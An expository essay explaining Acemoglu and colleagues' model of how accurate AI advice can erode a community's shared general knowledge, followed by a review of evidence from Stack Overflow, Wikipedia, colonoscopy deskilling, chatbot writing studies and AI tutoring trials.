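A potato farmer in a valley where new strains of blight keep arriving needs two kinds of knowledge. She needs general knowledge that is useful to everyone in the community, such as which strains are present and what stops them. She also needs case-specific knowledge of her own field, such as how wet it is and how far the damage has spread. Economists call these complements because each makes the other more valuable. For example, a perfect map of the damage helps her very little if she doesn't know what the disease is.

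A farmer who examines her plants to save her crop also helps her neighbours find out that a new strain has arrived. Acemoglu and colleagues give a similar example from software. An engineer who tracks down a rare bug mainly wants to get her own system working, but if she explains the fix on a public forum, most of the benefit goes to other people. Nobody pays her for that benefit, and her contribution is tiny compared with the shared stock of knowledge, so she ignores the benefit to others when she decides how much effort to make.

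Suppose each farmer now gets an AI system that studies photographs of her field and tells her where the damage is. In the basic version of the model, AI supplies only this case-specific knowledge and doesn't discover new strains or teach farmers more about the old ones. Because the advice is useful, the farmer has less need to spend an afternoon in the field, so she and her neighbours learn less.

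### The equations

Acemoglu and colleagues measure knowledge as precision, which is one divided by the variance of the error, so more precise knowledge means smaller errors. They write the stock of general knowledge in period t as X(t). It changes according to the rule

1/X(t+1) = 1/(X(t) + λ_G·E(t)) + Σ².

Here E(t) is the community's total learning effort and λ_G is how much each unit of effort adds to the stock. Dividing one by the new total turns precision back into variance. The last term, Σ², is the uncertainty added as the world changes, for example when a new strain of blight appears.

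If Σ² were zero, nothing would go out of date and the stock could never shrink. When Σ² is 0.5, a community that starts with a stock of 1 and learns nothing will have 0.67 in the next period. The stock also cannot exceed 1/Σ², which is 2 in this case, however hard everyone works. The model's warning therefore applies best to fields that change quickly.

A person makes two estimates, one about the general facts and one about her own case, and each counts as right if it falls within one unit of the truth. If errors follow a normal distribution, an estimate with precision τ is right with probability

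G(τ) = 2Φ(√τ) − 1,

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. A precision of 1 gives a 68% chance of being right, and a precision of 4 gives 95%. After that, extra precision helps very little.

The precision of her case-specific knowledge, Y, has three sources: what she knows before she starts, what she learns through her own effort e, and what AI tells her. Thus

Y = 1/σ² + λ_I·e + τ_A,

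where σ² is her initial uncertainty about her case, λ_I is how much she learns per unit of effort, and τ_A is the precision of the AI's advice. Getting only the general facts right is worth Δ_G, and getting both right adds Δ_X. Getting only the case right is worth nothing. The expected value of her decision is therefore Δ_G·G(X) + Δ_X·G(X)·G(Y).

Effort costs her e^α/α, with α above 1, so each extra unit costs more than the last. She stops when a little more effort would cost as much as it brings:

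Δ_X·G(X)·λ_I·g(Y) = e^(α−1).

The function g is the slope of G, or how much a little extra precision raises the chance of being right. The left side of the equation is the reward for more effort, and the right side is the added burden of that effort. General knowledge raises the reward through G(X), because a farmer who understands blight learns more from inspecting her plants. Accurate AI advice lowers the reward, because someone who already knows a lot about her case gains little by learning more. The equation leaves out her contribution to the shared stock of knowledge.

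### Better decisions now, worse ones later

The numbers in this example are illustrative and don't come from data. Let Δ_X = 1, Δ_G = 0, α = 2, λ_I = 1, σ² = 1 and Σ² = 0.5. Let λ_G times the size of the community be 10, and let the stock of general knowledge start at 1.

Without AI, each person's effort is about 0.144, and 49% of decisions succeed. An AI system with a precision of 4 cuts effort by 93%, to about 0.010, yet the success rate immediately rises to 67%. The chance of getting the general facts right is still 68%, but the chance of getting the case right rises from 72% to 97%.

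In the next period, the shared stock falls to 0.71 because the community has added only 0.1 to it instead of 1.4. Without AI, the stock would have grown to 1.10. Success with AI then drops to 59%, 54% and 50% over the next three periods and settles near 42%, compared with 51% without AI.

AI users are therefore ahead for three periods, and a period could be a year or a whole career. By the time they fall behind, the community has already lost half its stock of general knowledge. Someone who watched only the success rate would have missed this loss, because the rate was still higher than it would have been without AI. People who understand less of the general subject are also less able to give reasons for a decision or recognise bad advice, so human authorship could weaken well before performance falls below its old level.

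The shared stock of knowledge erodes but does not fully collapse. It settles at 0.32 instead of 1.14, sustained by the little effort people still make.

The same calculation with different levels of AI accuracy shows why the best level can lie in the middle.

| AI precision | Success at once | Success in the long run | General knowledge in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 49% | 51% | 1.14 |
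| 1 | 58% | 55% | 0.85 |
| 2 | 63% | 53% | 0.63 |
| 4 | 67% | 42% | 0.32 |
| 8 | 68% | 22% | 0.08 |

More accurate advice always helps at first, but each further gain in accuracy helps less. Doubling the precision from 4 to 8 raises immediate success by only about one percentage point but cuts long-run success almost in half. Losing general knowledge also does more harm as the shared stock shrinks, because a small amount of it makes the most difference to people who have very little of it.

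Acemoglu and colleagues prove that if people already know at least a modest amount about their own cases, long-run welfare, which also counts effort as a loss, has a single peak as AI accuracy rises. In this example the peak is at a precision of about 1. In some communities it is at zero, so any AI advice does more harm than good in the long run.

### When the stock disappears altogether

Full collapse depends on how sharply people cut their own learning effort when AI advice improves. The model measures this as effort elasticity, the percentage fall in effort for a 1% fall in the reward for effort. It equals 1/(α − 1). In the example it is 1, so a 10% smaller reward leads to 10% less effort. At an elasticity of 5, the same change cuts effort by 41%.

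The critical elasticity of effort with respect to its reward is 4. When the stock of knowledge is very small, halving it cuts the effort needed to maintain it to about a quarter. Halving the stock also reduces the reward for effort by a factor of √2, so people make less effort. With an elasticity of 4, their effort falls by a factor of (√2)⁴ = 4, also to a quarter. With a higher elasticity, it falls further, so people no longer replace all the knowledge that goes out of date, and the remaining stock is eventually lost.

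If the elasticity is below 4, a community that starts with some general knowledge always keeps some, although the amount approaches zero as AI approaches perfect accuracy. Above 4, there are two possibilities. If AI is accurate enough, general knowledge disappears whatever the community knew at the start. If AI is less accurate, the outcome depends on whether the community starts above or below a tipping point, and more accurate AI raises the tipping point. (In some communities the accuracy needed for collapse is zero, so knowledge would vanish even without AI.)

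A second example shows how suddenly this can happen. Here α is 1.2, which makes the elasticity 5. People with such a high elasticity make very little effort, so λ_G times the size of the community is set to one million. The other numbers are unchanged. Long-run success is 57% without AI, 64% with an AI precision of 1, 50% at 1.25, and zero at 1.3. The threshold is about 1.29, and someone who saw only the gain from 0 to 1 would not guess that it was so close.

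Acemoglu and colleagues prove that shared knowledge collapses under certain assumptions, but they don't estimate whether any real community meets them. Their model therefore doesn't support the claim that AI is mathematically guaranteed to destroy human knowledge. Social media users drew that claim from the model, according to *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026).

### A pause, a cap and better pooling

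Acemoglu and colleagues propose limiting the accuracy of AI advice by adding random noise to it, which they call garbling. Advice with a precision of 4 has an error variance of 0.25, so a regulator would add noise with a variance of 0.75 to reduce the precision to 1. The regulator would keep the limit permanently at the level that gives the highest long-run welfare.

If general knowledge has already fallen too far, a pause in AI advice would come first. People would have to learn for themselves, and the stock would recover enough for the community to stay above its tipping point once the advice returned. The pause has to begin in time, because a community with a high effort elasticity can have a tipping point even without AI, and below that point knowledge would keep falling during the pause.

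People who live through the pause would be worse off during it. Suppose the community in the first example, which could recover under a cap alone, instead bans AI advice after settling at 42% success. Success would drop to about 30% in the first period, because people would have lost the advice and not yet rebuilt their knowledge, and then rise to 44% in the next. Acemoglu and colleagues judge policies by average welfare over an unlimited future, which gives a temporary loss no weight. A hospital would find it much harder to disregard worse results for the patients it treated during the pause.

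Kallel and El Louadi doubt that a cap on AI accuracy is politically possible. A company that made its product worse alone would lose customers to its competitors. Accuracy also has many dimensions, so governments would struggle to define a limit and check that other countries kept to it. They think that rules for particular professions, or warnings like those on medicines, would be easier to introduce.

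In *Discussion of “AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse” and the geopolitical backdrop*, the economist Thiemo Fetzer sees geopolitics as another obstacle to reform. He argues that the United States, and to a lesser extent Britain, specialise in industries such as finance, marketing and online platforms, which profit from predictions about particular people. Markets reward those predictions much more than they reward checking claims or building shared knowledge. The countries with the most influence over AI would therefore have a lot to lose from reform.

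Better pooling of human knowledge is easier to defend than limiting AI. In the model, it always raises welfare in a community that still has general knowledge, because more people benefit from each person's effort and the extra knowledge encourages them to learn more. The MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) gives public forums, professional networks and open repositories as examples. In the first illustration, with an AI precision of 4 and no limit on AI, doubling how much the community pools from the same effort raises long-run success from 42% to about 50%.

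Pooling can only share lessons that someone has learned, however, and its returns diminish. The accuracy at which collapse becomes certain grows only with the logarithm of pooling capacity. In the second illustration, pooling ten times as much knowledge raises the threshold from 1.29 to about 1.95.

The MIT Stone Center also suggests policies that reduce people's reliance on AI without making its advice less accurate, but doesn't name any. One candidate is AI that asks questions before it offers answers. This design kept people thinking in Maier and colleagues' experiment with car features. Nobody has shown that it preserves a community's general knowledge, but it wouldn't require anyone to deliberately give a patient worse advice.

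### Is advice useless to people who don't understand it?

The harshest results depend on the assumption that getting a particular case right has no value unless the person also gets the general facts right. Acemoglu and colleagues defend this assumption with the example of a doctor who can see a patient's symptoms but can't treat them effectively without understanding the disease. That is plausible for a doctor who has only a list of symptoms, but less plausible for a farmer whose AI system tells her which product to spray, because she can follow the instruction without knowing any plant pathology.

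If correct case-specific knowledge had even a small value on its own, people would still make some effort when general knowledge had run out. Their effort would add to the stock of general knowledge, so it could never stay at zero, although accurate AI advice could still leave it much lower than before.

The assumption is more plausible than it looks because "general knowledge" has to come from somewhere even if the farmer lacks it. An instruction to use a particular spray is only as good as someone's knowledge of the current strain. Acemoglu and colleagues could therefore reply that an AI system that gives complete instructions already contains general knowledge, which will go out of date unless someone renews it. The main question is then whether people have to renew it or AI can do so too.

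### When AI adds to the stock

AI already adds general knowledge in some fields. Mathematics now has many AI proofs, and Kallel and El Louadi point to AlphaFold, an AI system whose predictions of protein structures are available to all biologists. They say the model's most consequential and most vulnerable assumption is that AI contributes no general knowledge.

This is a fair criticism of the basic model, but Acemoglu and colleagues relax the assumption in an extension. They add a fixed amount of AI-made knowledge, τ_syn, to the stock in every period:

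1/X(t+1) = 1/(X(t) + λ_G·E(t) + τ_syn) + Σ².

General knowledge can then never fall to zero. But more accurate personal advice still reduces human effort, and the stock settles at a lower level than it would with less accurate advice.

A small amount of AI-made knowledge can make up for the damage. In the first illustration, people without AI add about 1.5 to the stock in each period once the stock has settled. With an AI precision of 4, AI would have to add only about 0.1 per period, a fifteenth as much, to bring long-run success back to 51%. The stock of general knowledge would still be less than half its size without AI, but better case-specific advice would make up for the loss.

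This is good news for collective intelligence, at least with these numbers. It is less reassuring about human authorship, because people would decide equally well while knowing much less about the subject.

The extension also treats the amount of knowledge AI creates and the accuracy of its advice as separate, in order to study the effect of better advice while AI's discoveries stay the same. This leaves out the important possibility that both improve together, as they may in practice. Kallel and El Louadi propose letting AI's contribution grow with its accuracy, in which case the stock of knowledge could rise instead of fall.

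Acemoglu and colleagues do allow for this kind of joint improvement when AI helps people pool what they have learned (a role that Acemoglu and others examine in a separate model). They assume that pooling capacity grows exponentially with AI precision. The stock of knowledge still drains towards zero as AI approaches perfection if the growth rate is below 1/(2(α − 1)). With α = 2, each extra unit of AI precision must multiply pooling capacity by less than about 1.65 in the long run. Their proof does not cover faster growth.

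How much AI can add to shared knowledge will probably differ by field. Acemoglu and colleagues expect it to create real knowledge where a computer can check the results, as in games, searches for faster algorithms and formal proofs. Where checking is slow or expensive, models may learn from one another's unverified output. Even a checked result, such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, may not help people much until they understand it.

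### People who teach and maintain knowledge

Everyone in the model is alike and learns only to solve her own problem. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that real communities also contain people whose main work is to pass knowledge on. The grandmother in the title comes from evolutionary anthropology, where Kristen Hawkes and others argue that women past childbearing age helped humans evolve long lives and long childhoods by providing for younger relatives. Robbins argues that, similarly, a senior doctor doesn't train students or correct a textbook in order to treat her own next patient, so better AI advice gives her no reason to stop.

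In the equation, such people would add a steady amount to the stock, just as AI-made knowledge does. Robbins points out that the paper's extension therefore already contains the mathematics of the objection. A stock that gets a regular contribution can't fall to zero. In the first illustration, the extra 0.1 per period that restores long-run success could equally come from teachers and editors.

Acemoglu and colleagues come closest to this when they note that minimum years of medical training guarantee a baseline of learning. They treat training as making effort less elastic, which also prevents full collapse if the elasticity falls below 4. Robbins instead treats experienced people as a separate group with different motives. This difference suggests a policy of paying senior practitioners to audit AI advice and turn its mistakes into better standards, rather than adding noise to the advice.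 Robbins remarks that humans did not feed their young by "garbling the food supply to force children to forage".

But today's experts were once beginners who learned by working on ordinary cases. If AI takes over those cases, fewer people may be able to replace the experts when they retire. The steady contribution would then last for a generation before starting to shrink. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a model by Ide in which automating entry-level work has this effect inside firms. They can't answer Robbins with their own model because it doesn't include people who first learn and later teach.

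People who share knowledge for its own sake may also change their behaviour. *The two spheres of knowledge production* (Pearce, 2026) quotes a podcast interview in which Tao said that mathematicians have become reluctant to share their favourite problems. They used to publish such problems to inspire students, but now someone with an AI system may solve them before a student can. These mathematicians still want to teach, and may withhold the problems for that reason, but the shared stock of knowledge still loses those problems.

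### Where the freed effort goes

In the model, a person who puts less effort into her own case contributes less to the shared stock of knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi argue that she might use the time for something more useful. A doctor who gets through her routine cases faster could investigate a strange one and publish what she finds. AI could also help her write the report, so that each hour of her effort adds more to the shared stock. If people systematically moved the effort they saved into work of this kind, the model's central mechanism would fail.

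Acemoglu and colleagues partly answer this in another extension, where public contributions depend on effort raised to a power β and so can fall more slowly than effort. If β is one half, the 93% cut in effort from the first illustration reduces contributions by only about 74%. Full collapse then requires an effort elasticity above 4/β, which is 8 here. The basic results hold as long as contributions still fall when effort falls.

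That covers the doctor who cuts back on everything, though by different amounts, but not one who contributes more because she has less to do on her own cases. Acemoglu and colleagues could repeat their original point about incentives: publishing an unusual case mostly benefits other people, so she may spend the time on more patients or go home earlier. What she does probably depends on her employer, since a university hospital that promotes doctors for publishing would get a different result from a clinic that pays them per appointment.

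Kallel and El Louadi cite workplace studies in which AI helped customer support agents and writers work faster. The studies don't measure whether anyone used the time saved to add to public knowledge.

Kallel and El Louadi also place the model in a long history of similar fears. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warns that writing will make people forgetful, and later critics worried about printing, telephones and the internet. Societies adapted each time, partly by developing new skills. A model with two fixed kinds of knowledge can represent what people lose but not a new skill they gain, such as judging when a task is beyond an AI system's ability. Still, this history is weaker evidence about AI than it may seem. Readers have to apply a book's conclusions to their own problems, whereas AI can do that step as well, a difference Kallel and El Louadi acknowledge.

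### The missing measurement

Acemoglu and colleagues prove that an effort elasticity of 4 separates two very different outcomes, but they don't measure the elasticity. Kallel and El Louadi consider the missing measurement the most urgent gap. They expect the elasticity to vary a lot between fields. Licences, legal liability and professional pride keep doctors, lawyers and engineers learning even when AI answers well. People who learn only to finish a task, with nobody checking what they know, may stop much sooner. One average for the whole economy could hide a few fields that are close to collapse.

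Kallel and El Louadi suggest measuring people's response by comparing companies and regions that get AI assistants at different times. Researchers could record how often people in each group publish explanations, document their work or take on new kinds of public problems before and after the assistants arrive. The researchers would need to distinguish people who contribute a little less from people who stop contributing, because the second group matters more for collapse.

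Such a study would not directly measure the elasticity in Acemoglu and colleagues' model. Kallel and El Louadi define effort elasticity by how much effort falls as AI becomes more accurate, while the threshold of 4 applies to how much effort falls as the reward for it shrinks. The two can differ greatly. In the first illustration, AI cuts effort by 93% even though the elasticity in the model's sense is only 1, because the reward has nearly vanished. A survey that found people had almost stopped learning would therefore be strong evidence of erosion, but it wouldn't show that full collapse was near.

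Kallel and El Louadi also suggest testing whether AI advice itself gets worse in fields where people stop contributing. They call this decline the model's most distinctive prediction. The worry is reasonable, since AI systems learn from what people publish, but the original equations don't predict it, because they hold the AI's precision constant. In those equations, advice about each case stays accurate, and decisions get worse because people no longer know enough to use it. A better test would track the quality of people's final decisions over many years, especially in fast-changing fields where old general knowledge soon becomes unreliable.

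Evidence about public contributions is easier to collect. Acemoglu and colleagues cite falling activity on Stack Overflow and Wikipedia, which fits the first step of their argument. But Kallel and El Louadi point out that forum activity may fall either because programmers have stopped working through problems or because they now do so in private chats and internal company pages, where outsiders can't count it.

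## Are people contributing less and losing skills?

The clearest record of people contributing less comes from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow. Each post has a date, subject tags and other users' votes, so researchers can see what people stopped asking and when. Skill loss is harder to track because researchers have to test what a doctor or student can still do without AI.

### The emptying of Stack Overflow

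ChatGPT was released on 30 November 2022. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2023) compared Stack Overflow with four similar sites whose users were less likely to switch to ChatGPT, in order to separate ChatGPT's effect from other changes in how people used forums. Two of the sites served programmers in Russia and China, where OpenAI didn't officially offer ChatGPT. The other two covered university and research mathematics, which the free version handled badly at the time.

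Relative to those sites, posts on Stack Overflow fell by an average of 16% after ChatGPT launched, and the gap had reached about 25% by the end of April 2023. Weekly posts fell from around 60,000 to 40,000 in six months. They had been falling since 2016, but only by about 7,000 a year. Users rated the remaining posts about as highly as before, which suggests that ChatGPT was displacing good posts as well as bad ones.

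The fall then accelerated. The table uses counts of new questions from PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026).

| Period | New questions |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2,183,926 |
| 2020 | 1,855,259 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |
| January to July 2026 | 12,322 |

In July 2026 people asked roughly 47 questions a day, compared with nearly 6,700 a day in March 2014, the busiest month. The counts leave out deleted questions, and moderators have had longer to delete old ones, so the true fall is probably steeper.

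Programmers had other reasons to leave. Newcomers had complained for years about hostile moderation, and PPC Land mentions research in which 49% of 968 posts by new users were closed, got no response or received low scores without explanation. But this can explain only part of the fall. Between 2020 and 2022, the number of questions fell by about 15% a year. If that rate had continued, the site would still have received more than 800,000 questions in 2025, over seven times the actual number.

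### Has the reasoning stopped, or only moved?

On a hopeful reading, the forum has lost only its routine questions. If a thousand people have already asked how to reverse a list in Python, the archive loses little when nobody asks again.

Early evidence supported this. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* describes a working paper by Neha Sharma and Simin Li, who counted a question as novel if its combination of subject tags had never appeared before. In the months after ChatGPT's launch, questions on existing topics fell by 13.4%, or about 10,700 a month, while novel questions rose by 3.9%, or about 1,700 a month.

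Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, tracked the change over three years, using a language model to grade the difficulty of 54,600 questions about Python, the most popular programming language on the site. Basic questions fell from about 33% of questions to 7%, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. Most of the decline in easy questions came from popular topics, where AI models had the most past answers to learn from.

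However, these figures are shares of a much smaller total. Han and colleagues estimate that by late 2025 the number of questions across 30 programming languages was about 80% below its earlier trend. If people posted 100 questions before ChatGPT, 15 of them advanced, that drop would leave 20 questions, about 11 of them advanced. PPC Land's raw counts show a 97% fall in the monthly total between 2022 and December 2025, which would leave only three questions, fewer than two of them advanced. If the mix of Python questions is typical of the site, people now post fewer hard questions as well as fewer easy ones. In July 2026 the whole site received fewer questions than the monthly *increase* in novel questions that Sharma and Li found in 2023. The hopeful reading is much less plausible for the fourth year after ChatGPT's release than it was for the first.

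The reasoning may instead have moved into private chats. A programmer who once described her bug on Stack Overflow may now think just as hard about it with a chatbot, but the next person with the same bug can't read the conversation. As del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out, only the AI company can learn from it. The company might use it to improve its model, and programmers would then solve the bug faster than before. But they still couldn't see where the answer came from, argue with it or correct it for everyone else, as they could on a public page. Programmers as a group would keep their ability to solve problems but lose some control over the knowledge they rely on.

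The posts that remain aren't all independent human work either. In *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (2026), Kim, Vitale and colleagues sorted active Stack Overflow users by whether they had mostly asked or mostly answered questions in the year before ChatGPT's release. In the following year, the habitual askers asked less and answered more. Their answers also became more similar to those GPT-3.5 gave to the same questions, although the site had banned AI-generated content. The people who had asked the questions accepted a smaller share of these answers than before. Habitual answerers posted fewer answers but had a larger share accepted. AI seems to have let less experienced users answer more questions without making their answers as useful as those of the experts, who were answering less.

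Counting posts on one platform can't show which of these happened, as Kallel and El Louadi note, but other data could. AI companies hold logs of what programmers ask. Under privacy safeguards, researchers could use them to check whether people test ideas and explain what they tried, or paste in an error message and take the answer. They could also look at what happens when a widely used piece of software changes. If a correct public explanation of each common fault still appears within days, on any website, the knowledge commons has moved to other sites. If explanations take longer or never appear, it is eroding. To test whether only routine questions have gone, researchers would need to count hard questions that nobody has answered before, rather than measure their share.

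### Wikipedia's readers and editors

Wikipedia has clearly lost readers, but the evidence that AI has reduced its number of editors is weak. The first results showed little change of any kind. *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (Reeves, Yin and Simperl, 2024) compared page views in twelve languages before and after ChatGPT's release and found a significant fall only in Swedish.

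An average over millions of articles can hide a change in some of them, so in *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, Lyu, Siderius and colleagues (2025) looked for articles that ChatGPT could replace. They took 2,206 popular articles created since January 2020, had GPT-3.5 write an encyclopedia entry under each title, and measured how closely the two texts matched. They then compared the half that GPT-3.5 matched most closely with the other half. The team included Acemoglu and Ozdaglar, who later helped build the model of knowledge collapse.

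After ChatGPT's launch, articles in the first half received about 29,000 fewer views a month in their first six months of existence than the comparison predicted. They also received about seven fewer edits a month, but that estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. Articles more than ten months old showed no clear difference in editing.

"Fewer" is also relative here, because activity on the articles that GPT-3.5 could imitate barely changed while activity on the others rose. GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021, so the others probably included more pages about later events, and a busy year for news might explain some of the gap.

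The fall in readers has since become clearer. According to the Pew Research Center, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in October 2025 that human page views were about 8% lower than a year earlier. Bots made more than 88 billion views that year. In its draft plan for 2026–27, the Foundation writes that nearly 90% of visitors have historically arrived through Google, and that this traffic is in "structural decline".

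Part of the cause is Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, though estimates of their effect differ widely. Southern (2026), in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic*, reports a University of Washington estimate that they cut visits from search engines by about 5%, and notes that Google disputes the measure. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites a figure of about 15% for English Wikipedia articles. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) puts the loss to English Wikipedia at roughly 100 million visits a month. A writer in Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, The Signpost (2026), doubts that AI summaries are the main reason for the longer decline, which one analytics firm measured at 23% between 2022 and 2025. The writer suspects a generational change.

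Whatever the cause, fewer readers could eventually mean fewer editors, because most people read Wikipedia before they think of editing it. The Foundation estimates that about 1.5 billion people read it each month and 273,000 edit it, or one editor for every 5,500 readers. It also says that new people aren't replacing the most active administrators fast enough, a shortage that volunteers noticed long ago. Programmers post questions on Stack Overflow because they need answers, which chatbots can provide. But a chatbot gives someone who corrects the date of a battle on Wikipedia no direct reason to stop, because she isn't editing to get something she needs.

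### Finding growths without the machine

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel through a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four clinics in Poland started using AI to highlight possible growths on the screen, but they still did some examinations without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology) compares the examinations done without AI in the three months before the clinics adopted it with those done in the three months after.

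Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of unaided colonoscopies before they started using AI, and in 22.4% afterwards. The study covered 1,443 of these examinations by 19 doctors, and with a sample that size the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 10 percentage points. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so the decline was among people who already had the skill.

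It looks like deskilling, the loss of the ability to do a task unaided after doing it with a machine's help. But the study was observational, and every clinic got AI at about the same time, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. The researchers could adjust only for characteristics they had recorded, such as age and sex. A stronger study would introduce AI at randomly chosen clinics first and use the rest for comparison.

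The detection rate also can't show whether the doctors became worse at recognising adenomas or got used to waiting for the machine to highlight something. The habit could wear off in a week of work without AI, whereas a lost ability might take months to rebuild. The study didn't follow the doctors long enough to tell which had happened.

### What chatbot users remember of their essays

Kosmyna and colleagues (2025), in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, had 54 people in the Boston area write short essays while scalp sensors recorded their brains' electrical activity. One group used ChatGPT, another used a search engine and a third used neither. Over three sessions, the ChatGPT users showed the weakest connectivity, a measure of how closely activity in different parts of the brain is linked. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users could not correctly quote anything from the essay they had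 just written, compared with only two people in each of the other groups.

In a fourth session, former ChatGPT users wrote without help and did worse than people who had never used it. Kosmyna and colleagues call this the accumulation of "cognitive debt". Only 18 people came back for that session, nine of them former ChatGPT users. Those nine were writing unaided for the first time in the experiment, while the comparison group had already done so three times, so practice may explain some of the difference. Kallel and El Louadi add that neuroscientists dispute whether lower connectivity means impaired thinking. Brain activity presumably also falls when a person uses a calculator for long division.

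Participants' inability to quote their own text is more informative than the brain recordings. It shows that someone can put her name to an argument and be unable to repeat it a few minutes later, let alone defend it, which is a small but clear failure of human authorship. It doesn't show that anyone's memory was damaged, since people can't remember sentences they never composed.

In a later and much larger study, *Experimental evidence of the effects of large language models versus web search on depth of learning*, Melumad and Yun (2025) ran seven experiments with 10,462 participants to measure how much people learn. Participants read about an everyday topic, such as planting a vegetable garden, either in a chatbot's summary or by following web links, and then wrote advice for someone else. Those who read the summary wrote shorter and less original advice, and readers were less inclined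 to follow it. This happened even when both groups had access to the same facts. The experiments tested what people took away from one search, so they can't show a lasting loss of ability. But they are relevant to the knowledge commons, because giving advice is one way people pass on what they learn.

### Why AI tutors help some students and harm others

If using AI always replaced thinking, AI tutors should make students worse. Three randomised trials reported in 2026 gave three different answers.

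In Sierra Leone, eight weeks of teacher-led lessons using Google's Gemini tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 60th percentile. Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (2026) equates this gain to more than a year of typical progress. Google was testing its own product, but the effect is large. Stronger students gained the most, so the tutor may have widened the gap between them and their classmates.

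Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee that used the practice site Khan Academy with an AI tutor. The gains were small and similar to those from Khan Academy without the tutor. Students could open the tutor at any time but seldom did.

Access to an AI tutor lowered students' grades at a US university. Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*, compared sections of the same courses across 30 instructors and found that final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower where students had the tutor. A drop of that size would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 36th.

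These trials differ in country, age, subject and length, so comparing them can't isolate the cause. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani, Sungu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in Turkey that comes closer, because it varied only the kind of help students received. Nearly a thousand high-school students were given practice problems in mathematics. Some used an ordinary chatbot built on GPT-4, while others used a version that drew on teachers' notes and gave hints instead of answers. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the hinting version raised them by 127%. On a later exam without AI, students who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI, while students who had used the hinting version did about as well as those without it.

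The ordinary chatbot let students finish problems they hadn't understood, and this showed in their exam results. The tool that gave hints prevented this harm. Students did far better in practice with it, but their unaided skill did not measurably improve. A school that looked only at homework marks would have judged both tools effective.

What AI replaces probably matters as much as how it is designed. In a crowded classroom, a student who is stuck may otherwise get no help, so an AI tutor adds explanation without removing much effort. A university student with a deadline can usually solve the problem slowly, but the tutor lets her skip the slow work she would have learned from. Having a teacher in charge may also help, because the teacher can decide when students should struggle. This would fit the results from Sierra Leone and the US university, although neither trial was designed to test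 it.

### When one person's lost skill matters to everyone

A group can do well even as most of its members lose a skill. Few programmers can write machine code, but programming has flourished because a small number of people maintain the tools that write it for everyone else. Losing a skill becomes a problem when the group depends on many people having it at once.

How many people need to keep a skill depends partly on whether they can share the work of checking. If one mathematician finds a gap in a published proof, every reader gets the correction. But if the doctor and the machine both miss an adenoma during a colonoscopy, no one will find it later by reviewing the examination. Mathematics can therefore leave proof-checking to a few specialists, while hospitals need a skilled doctor at every colonoscopy.

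Losing skill also makes it harder to supervise an accurate machine. The reviewer must already be someone who rarely overrules a correct answer, and a reviewer who stops practising gets worse at telling correct answers from mistakes. Eventually she may get the best results by approving everything. The hospital then has a reviewer with the authority to overrule the machine but no sound basis for doing so.

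Losses among beginners take longer to show. Suppose a department has thirty doctors who all learned to work without AI, and one retires each year. If their replacements can work only with AI, twenty doctors will still be able to work without it after ten years, and the department's results with AI will look the same throughout. After thirty years, nobody there will have that skill or be able to teach it.

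Han and colleagues see a hint of this in programming, where beginners traditionally started with the easy problems that are now disappearing from Stack Overflow. They also found that after ChatGPT's release, the extra pay developers earn for knowing a particular language fell more for juniors than for seniors in 11 of 17 languages. That is weak support, because if a coin toss determined which group lost more in each language, juniors would lose more in at least 11 of them about one time in six.

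Lost skills also matter on days when the AI system doesn't work. Suppose that doctors who used to find adenomas in 28% of patients now find them in 34% with AI and 22% without it. On average, the clinic finds adenomas in more patients than before as long as AI is available for more than half of its examinations. That condition is easy to meet, so accepting some deskilling looks worthwhile when judged by the average.

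The average doesn't show whether failures happen separately or all at once. A tired doctor makes mistakes only on her own patients, but when a shared system goes down, every clinic that uses it falls to 22% at the same time. An outage is obvious, but if an update or a new camera makes the system worse, doctors who can no longer work without it may not notice, because they have nothing to compare it with. This is another case of correlated error, one that skilled users would once have caught.

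### How far the calculator comparison carries

People had similar worries about calculators. The comparison is better than critics of AI usually admit, because researchers studied how calculators affected students. *Effects of Hand-Held Calculators in Precollege Mathematics Education* (Hembree and Dessart, 1986) combined 79 research reports and found that students who used calculators alongside ordinary teaching generally became better at working with pencil and paper. The exception was fourth grade (about age nine or ten), where sustained use seemed to hold back average students' basic skills.

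So a machine that does part of a task needn't weaken the user's skills if she learns the basics in the usual way. This agrees with the results from Turkey. It also suggests that timing matters, so a tool that helps a fifteen-year-old can harm a nine-year-old.

The comparison with calculators is weaker when it comes to checking. A calculator gives the right answer to whatever someone types in, so users rarely need long division to catch its mistakes. Many AI systems are usually right, but their wrong answers look like their right ones. Where AI becomes as dependable as a calculator, as it nearly is for computer-checked proofs, forgetting the old method does little harm. It does more harm in medicine and law, where a person still has to catch the errors.

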